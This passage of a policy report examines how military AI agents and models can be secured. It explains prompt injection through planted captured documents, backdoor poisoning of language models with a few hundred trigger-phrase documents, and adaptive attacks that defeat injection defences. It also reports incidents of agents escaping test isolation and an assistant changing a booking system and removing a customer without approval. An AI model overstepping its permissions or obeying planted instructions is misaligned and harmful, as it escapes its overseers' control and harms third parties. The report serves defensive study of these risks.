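**Separate identities.** Each agent should have its own account and cryptographic keys, and the network should reject any agent that is not in a central register. Security staff can then see whether an officer or the officer's agent sent an email, and can switch off the agent without locking out the officer. Separate identities do not stop injection, because a compromised agent still uses its own valid key. The drawbacks are mostly administrative. Staff would have to issue, renew and cancel keys for perhaps hundreds of thousands of agents, and a sergeant who builds an agent in ten minutes may have to wait a day for it to be registered.

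**Human approval.** A person should approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are. If the agent decided, it might follow a planted instruction in which the action was described as routine. Approval takes time, though often less than the agent saves. If a person's check added five minutes to the 90 seconds for each spot report, the process would take six and a half minutes instead of 20.

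Human review of agents' actions becomes less reliable with repetition, because a person who has approved 300 correct actions will look less carefully at the next one. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, has people check all its agents' work and decides step by step what the agents may do alone. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, also describes daily check-ins between agents and staff. These are useful for retraining, but someone has to stop a harmful action, such as deleting a log, before the agent takes it.

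Organisations should log prompts, tool calls, memory, decisions and permission changes, and agents should not be able to alter the logs. A full log lets investigators trace an email back to the document that prompted it. But the agencies concede that such logs are long, repetitive and hard to interpret. GenAI.mil's agents averaged about 180,000 sessions a week in April. At two minutes a session, reading all the records would take 6,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 150 people. Reading one session in 100 would take 60 hours and miss most rare attacks. The logs also gather sensitive text in one place, so they need as much protection as the files the agents read.

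Other recommendations have similar trade-offs. A second agent can check the first agent's plan against policy, but this doubles much of the computing work, and the same hidden text may deceive both agents. Phased deployment, in which an agent gains autonomy as it proves reliable, delays the benefits. It also tests ordinary reliability better than resistance to attack, since an enemy may wait until the agent has more autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added in follow-up advice in July that operators may need a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Halting an agent disrupts little if staff still know how to do the work by hand.

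### Letting the summariser send orders

The brigade's summariser has so far only written a page of intelligence. Suppose the operations officer now lets it draft short orders from that page and wants it to send them too. An order to move a company is sensitive and not low-risk, so under the allied guidance the summariser should not send it. The summariser might be allowed to send a routine request for a fuel report, if the amount of fuel does not reveal much.

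Before deciding whether to let the AI send orders without approval, the officer should work out how much time that would save. If the staff issue 40 orders a day and need 15 minutes to write each one, writing takes ten hours. With AI drafts, an officer might spend 90 seconds approving each of 35 routine orders and ten minutes on each of the five that matter most, or about an hour and three-quarters in all. Drafting therefore saves more than eight hours a day. Sending without approval could save at most the remaining hour and three-quarters, and it is the only source of danger from unapproved orders.

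If the brigade wants the summariser's orders to go out electronically, it can follow the agencies' suggestion to separate agents that read from agents that act. One model reads patrol reports and captured documents and writes the page. Another uses that page to draft the order on a fixed form, choosing the unit, task, place and time from lists. A program with no language model in it sends the form once an officer has signed it. A hidden instruction in a captured document could still influence the choice of unit or place, but it could not add tonight's patrol positions to the order, because the form has no space for free text.

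The sending program can reach only the brigade's own battalions, and its permission covers one order and expires after ten minutes. It has its own identity, so each battalion can see that AI drafted the order and which officer approved it. The officer's digital signature covers the exact wording, because otherwise the transmitted order could differ from the approved draft. A log on a separate server keeps the source documents, the draft and the final text. A switch turns off sending without turning off drafting.

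These measures make the process slower and less flexible. An order that does not fit the form, such as "wait for the engineers unless the river rises", has to be written by hand. The form also needs updating whenever a new unit joins the brigade, and staff will sometimes forget to do this when they are busy.

An officer who approves drafts may stop checking them carefully if dangerous ones are rare. If one draft in 500 is dangerous, an officer who checks 40 a day will see one about every twelve days. The brigade could insert a few deliberately wrong drafts each week, block them from transmission, and count how many the officer catches.

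A plausible false order is harder to catch than a strange one. If a planted document states that engineers have mined a bridge, the summariser could draft an order that sends the fuel trucks the long way round. The officer might sign it because it looks prudent, and every permission, identity and log would have worked as intended. The approval screen could show that the order depends on a single captured paper, which would give the officer a reason to send a drone to the bridge first. That check might take an hour and would delay the fuel.

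### Incidents so far

No security incident involving GenAI.mil's models or agents in military use had become public by late 2026. The suspected hack on launch day was a false alarm. The absence of public incidents is only weak evidence of safety, because the department has reasons to keep a successful attack secret. Victims may also not know they were attacked, since actions caused by an injected instruction can appear in logs as authorised. Without a department-wide reporting programme like the one in the House bill, a unit that noticed something odd might treat it as a software fault.

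Civilian cases show that agents can exceed their limits even without an attacker. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents under test had got around their isolation and helped break into another company's platform. In the same month, an Australian user's AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had asked for a place in a class and had approved neither action. A supply agent in the brigade might likewise get its own unit's spare parts sooner by cancelling another unit's order.

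## What attack tests and audits have found

Armed forces disclose few AI security incidents, so most evidence on whether safeguards work comes from deliberate attacks on AI components and from audits of the programmes that run them. Civilian researchers have published most of the quantitative results, mainly from attacks on language models in laboratories and online contests. A security officer has to judge how far each result applies to a classified network or a drone's camera.

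### GARD, SABER and the battlefield

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. Its researchers studied defences against evasion and poisoning, and released software and datasets that anyone can use to measure how well a model resists known attacks. Two laboratories can use these tools to run the same attacks on their models and compare the scores. The scores are weak evidence of how well a model would work in field conditions, such as when it has to recognise a muddy truck seen at an angle through smoke.

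Researchers have confirmed that poisoning, model theft and evasion with physical patches are possible, but they have usually tested these attacks in simulations or under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. According to DARPA, nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

The lack of a battlefield demonstration mostly reflects how little anyone has measured, rather than an exaggerated threat. Laboratory results probably overstate how often a given pattern would work, since dust, distance and movement can all make it fail. But an enemy at war has months to try patterns and many trucks to try them on.

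DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to measure how much AI vulnerabilities matter in operation, on the ground and in the air. In its call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA asks for a red team that can make this assessment. The test systems are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras.

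DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team must consider effects on several sensors, in reply to a bidder who asked whether fooling one would be enough. This makes the test more realistic and harder for the attacker. If a netting pattern fooled the colour camera on 60 per cent of passes and the thermal camera on 20 per cent, and the two failed independently, both would fail on only 12 per cent of passes. The brigade's classifier uses only photographs, so an enemy can defeat it by fooling one camera.

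DARPA also plans to give the red team different amounts of information about the systems. An enemy who has captured a drone and copied its model knows much more than one who has only seen it fly over. If attacks work only for testers who have the model file, keeping that file secret is very important, and the brigade should perhaps rate the classifier's confidentiality above moderate. If attacks work almost as well without the file, money is better spent on checking labels than on protecting the file.

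SABER's red team will include specialists in both network intrusion and physical deception. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, told DARPA that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm. For example, an intruder might slightly raise the confidence a classifier needs before it labels an object on the map, on the same night that the enemy hangs up camouflage netting. The performance testers probably wouldn't detect the intruder, and the netting would probably fall outside what the security assessor checks.

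No SABER test results appear to be public, so an authorising official who has to approve a drone classifier this year cannot rely on the programme for a success rate. In February 2026, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop SABER's tools and techniques.

### Department exercises and the test office

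In January 2025 the department reported that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

That figure is a count of findings, not a failure rate, and it doesn't show how many were serious. The participants were also looking for mistakes that would matter to a doctor, which differ from those an enemy would try to cause. The choice of testers is still worth copying, because a nurse notices a wrong dose that an engineer would miss, and an intelligence analyst would notice an implausible artillery position in the brigade's summary.

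Matthew Kuan Johnson's division leads the department's red teaming of the most advanced models, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, but the results do not appear to be public. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, does publish findings, but it lacked the data to judge Cyber Command's combined systems. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, to eliminate work he considered duplicative. Some of it may well have been, but a smaller office will have even more trouble collecting the data it lacked.

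### How few documents can poison a model

The civilian evidence is more precise. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in earlier studies that an attacker must control a fixed share of a large language model's training text, such as 0.1 per cent, to poison it. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The assumption had made these models look fairly safe from poisoning. For the largest model in the new study, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length the team used, a lot for an attacker to write and place.

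The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

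The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the poisoned text was only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and very little on the amount of clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The hidden behaviour in those tests was more dangerous because the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

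The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other behaviours or larger models. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, and a subtler behaviour might need more documents. Their largest model is small by the standards of 2026. They also put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would get past a developer's filters. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, further training on clean text slowly weakened a hidden behaviour, and the speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

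Even so, the result matters for the brigade's summariser, which runs on a commercial language model. Such models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. If a model has learned a hidden behaviour from that text, installing it on a classified network doesn't remove the behaviour. Although the enemy can't access the network, a captured document fed to the summariser can still contain the trigger phrase.

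Sampling the training data worked reasonably well for the classifier, but it does not work here because the poisoned documents are too rare. At the average length of the poisoned documents, the training data for the largest model in the study would fill about 155 million documents. Reviewers would need to read about 1.9 million of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents. At a minute each, that would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Software can filter text much faster, but someone has to specify what it should look for. A brigade that rents a closed commercial model also has no access to the training data.

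The researchers poisoned only text, so the study does not show that 250 altered pictures would fool a classifier. Officials should ask the contractor which findings also apply to image models. If they are told that 99.9 per cent of the pictures came from trusted sources, they should ask how many pictures make up the other 0.1 per cent.

### Attacks on agents

In 2025, Zou and colleagues ran the largest public contest to attack AI agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants tried to make 22 agents break their own rules in 44 realistic settings, for example by disclosing data or making forbidden payments. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

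That is a success rate of about 3.3 per cent, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 3.3 per cent chance, 20 attempts would give a 49 per cent chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts about 97 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and copy what works. In the study, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

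The contest's agents are old by now, and current ones may resist the same attacks much better. Its participants also had an advantage over the brigade's enemy, because they could see how an agent responded and adjust their attacks. An enemy who plants a document for a patrol to find usually gets no reply and may not know whether anyone fed it to the summariser.

But the enemy can practice attacks on the public versions of GenAI.mil's models. The government versions may have different instructions and filters, so some of these attacks will fail against them, though the contest suggests that many will still work. A secret model that nobody outside the force can query would give more protection against such practice, as long as its developer did not build it on a public model.

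### Defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team designed its attacks around each defence, more than 90 per cent succeeded against most of the 12.

The original tests were mostly done in good faith, but they used fixed collections of known attacks. A defence can learn to recognise those attacks and still be easy to deceive with new ones, so a good score didn't show that it was hard to deceive. An assessor could make the same mistake by testing the brigade's summariser with the same 200 planted documents after every update. The score would probably improve each time because the supplier would know what to train against.

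Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power and knowledge of each defence, so the 90 per cent figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for routine operations. Military planners usually want the worst case, though, because a state's cyber units have both time and computing power. The study tested what models say and do when someone tries to deceive them, so its results give no reason to doubt a control outside the model, such as a program that cannot send anything an officer has not signed.

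An adaptive test costs more than a fixed one because it needs people who can invent new attacks and has to be redone from the start when the defence changes. An official with money for only one adaptive test should spend it on the component whose output leads most directly to an order or a target.

### What GAO learned from ten programmes

Attack tests measure how a component behaves, but people in the programme have to order the tests and act on the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the management side in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The report covers the department's approach to "Responsible AI", its name for making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

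GAO surveyed ten components (parts of the department), including the Army, the Marine Corps, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies. Each answered for one AI use case, such as automatic target recognition or agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives most of the figures in the table.

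| Subject | Answers for the ten use cases |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 yes, 3 "don't know" |
| Risks identified in operation | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Requirements that match the tenets | 4 had none |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 set up or begun |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps |

The most worrying result is that three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system. Because a failed model's output looks normal, a force without monitoring may never learn of the failure. An answer of "don't know" also does not satisfy US rules, which require either a monitoring plan or written acceptance of the risk of not having one.

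One innocent explanation is that some projects were at an early stage, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Another is that an official in a development office may not know what the unit that receives the system will do. But the Tailoring Guide calls for the conditions for retraining to be settled before deployment, and nobody can settle them without knowing who will monitor the output. The seven who said yes were describing a plan, and GAO did not test whether the monitoring would detect a striped tank.

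Every AI component has some operational risk, if only a rate of ordinary error, so the six teams that found risks did not necessarily do worse than the four that found none. Those four either had not looked yet or had looked badly.

GAO did not choose its ten use cases at random and says the results cannot be generalised, so the three "don't know" answers about monitoring plans do not show that three in ten military AI systems lack one. Officials had counted 378 use cases by February 2026 and believed the true number was higher. Even in a random sample of ten, three such answers would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of the total. The survey also ended before Hegseth pressed everyone to move faster in his January 2026 strategy, although GAO updated its summaries of the cases to March 2026.

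The tenets also cover more than cybersecurity and are not firmly binding. Czyz pointed out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. A programme could have a robust model without following the tenets, and matching every tenet would not rule out a model that netting defeats. The survey does show that some officials close to these systems could not answer a basic question about them.

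Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two written answers that explain part of the difficulty. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where many of the most sensitive components run. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data, algorithms or characteristics. In both cases, the programme may know what to check but be unable to check it. Buyers can solve the Air Force's problem by demanding access to test data before they sign contracts. The department could solve the Marine Corps's problem itself by approving the tools for those networks.

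### Too few people to do the checking

The Responsible AI Division is meant to help all these programmes. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, but only three had been filled by February 2026. If three people divided the 378 known use cases equally, each would have 126 cases a year and about 14 working hours for each one. The components carry out most of the work, so the division doesn't have to examine every case. But it also leads the red teaming of advanced models, and a serious attack test takes far longer than 14 hours.

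Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. A council where components share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four components had problems in that period that collaboration could have eased, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

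In a speech that NPR quotes, Hegseth argues against more oversight because staff work and committees take months or years. The council did not meet for most of a year, which is consistent with his argument. But the four components needed answers during that time, and closing the council did not get them answers any faster.

The shortage extends well beyond one division. Mark Gorak, who oversees the department's cyber workforce programmes, said in November 2026 that the department was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that training for every cybersecurity role will now include AI. The department also plans to hire through practical tests, and candidates may use AI to finish in time.

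Mandatory training is an improvement, because an assessor who doesn't know what evasion is will not ask about it. Its value depends on what it teaches, and the announcement is clearer about using a model to sort network alerts than about the separate skill of working out whether an enemy can deceive a model. Commanders and operators need some of this knowledge too. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members must recognise when they should not defer to a machine's judgement.

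The department may not know how many people already have these skills. In December 2023, GAO recommended that it assign responsibility and set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, but those recommendations were still open in May 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists access to experts and early testing among the challenges of buying AI across the federal government. The armed forces are therefore competing with other agencies and AI companies for the same few testers.

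### Why a passed test is weak evidence

More testers would help, but even a good test covers very few of the conditions a component will encounter. Suppose the brigade wants to test its classifier on 20 types of vehicle, 10 kinds of paint or netting, 6 kinds of weather, 8 viewing angles, 5 distances and 4 light levels. That makes 192,000 combinations, so a test with 2,000 photographs, each showing a different combination, would cover about 1 per cent of them.

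A 1 per cent sample may be enough to test for ordinary errors if testers choose the photographs at random from the conditions the brigade expects. But an enemy looks for the combination of conditions where the classifier does worst, and may use a kind of netting that was not on the test list.

Hidden behaviour from poisoning is even harder to find by testing, because testers who don't know the trigger could run a million documents through the summariser without finding it. Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can miss such behaviour.

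A test result also applies only to one version of one model in one setting. If the contractor retrains the classifier every 12 weeks and a thorough red-team test takes three weeks, the brigade must either wait three weeks for each new version or use an untested one for a quarter of the time. A new connection, like the one that let the summariser's notes leave the headquarters, can make the result out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

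A team can also fit its component to the test without intending to cheat. Engineers see which photographs the classifier got wrong, add similar ones to the training data and test again. After ten rounds the classifier is closely fitted to the test, and its score no longer shows how it would do on netting that neither the engineers nor the testers have seen.

### What tests are still good for

Testing can still rank systems. Suppose two companies each offer the brigade a classifier, and a red team tries the same 100 netting patterns on both. The first classifier misses the vehicles with 40 of the patterns and the second with eight. Neither figure predicts how well the classifier will perform in a war, but the gap is far too large to be chance, and the brigade should buy the second unless it has another serious fault. If the scores were 12 and eight, the difference could easily be chance, and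 price would be a better reason to choose. The ranking applies only to that kind of attack, since the better classifier might still have been trained on poisoned images.

Failures are also much stronger evidence than passes. One planted document that changes the intelligence summary proves that the summariser has a weakness, even if the other 199 had no effect. If a tester finds that document in an afternoon, an enemy intelligence unit will probably find one like it. Fixing failures that are this easy to find makes the enemy spend more time and money, and some enemies will give up or turn to something easier, but it doesn't make a component secure. Many of these failures, such as the missing logs in the NGC2 prototype, have nothing to do with the model.

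A red team should therefore report how much effort an attack took as well as whether it succeeded. The system has failed both when testers report "we changed the summary after three hours with public tools" and when they report "we changed it after six weeks with a copy of the model", but the two results call for different decisions. An official might reasonably accept the second for a summary that an analyst checks, but should refuse the first. Testers can also repeat the measurement with every version. If the time to the first success falls from six weeks to two days after an update, the brigade knows something has gone wrong, even if the new model scores better on every ordinary test.
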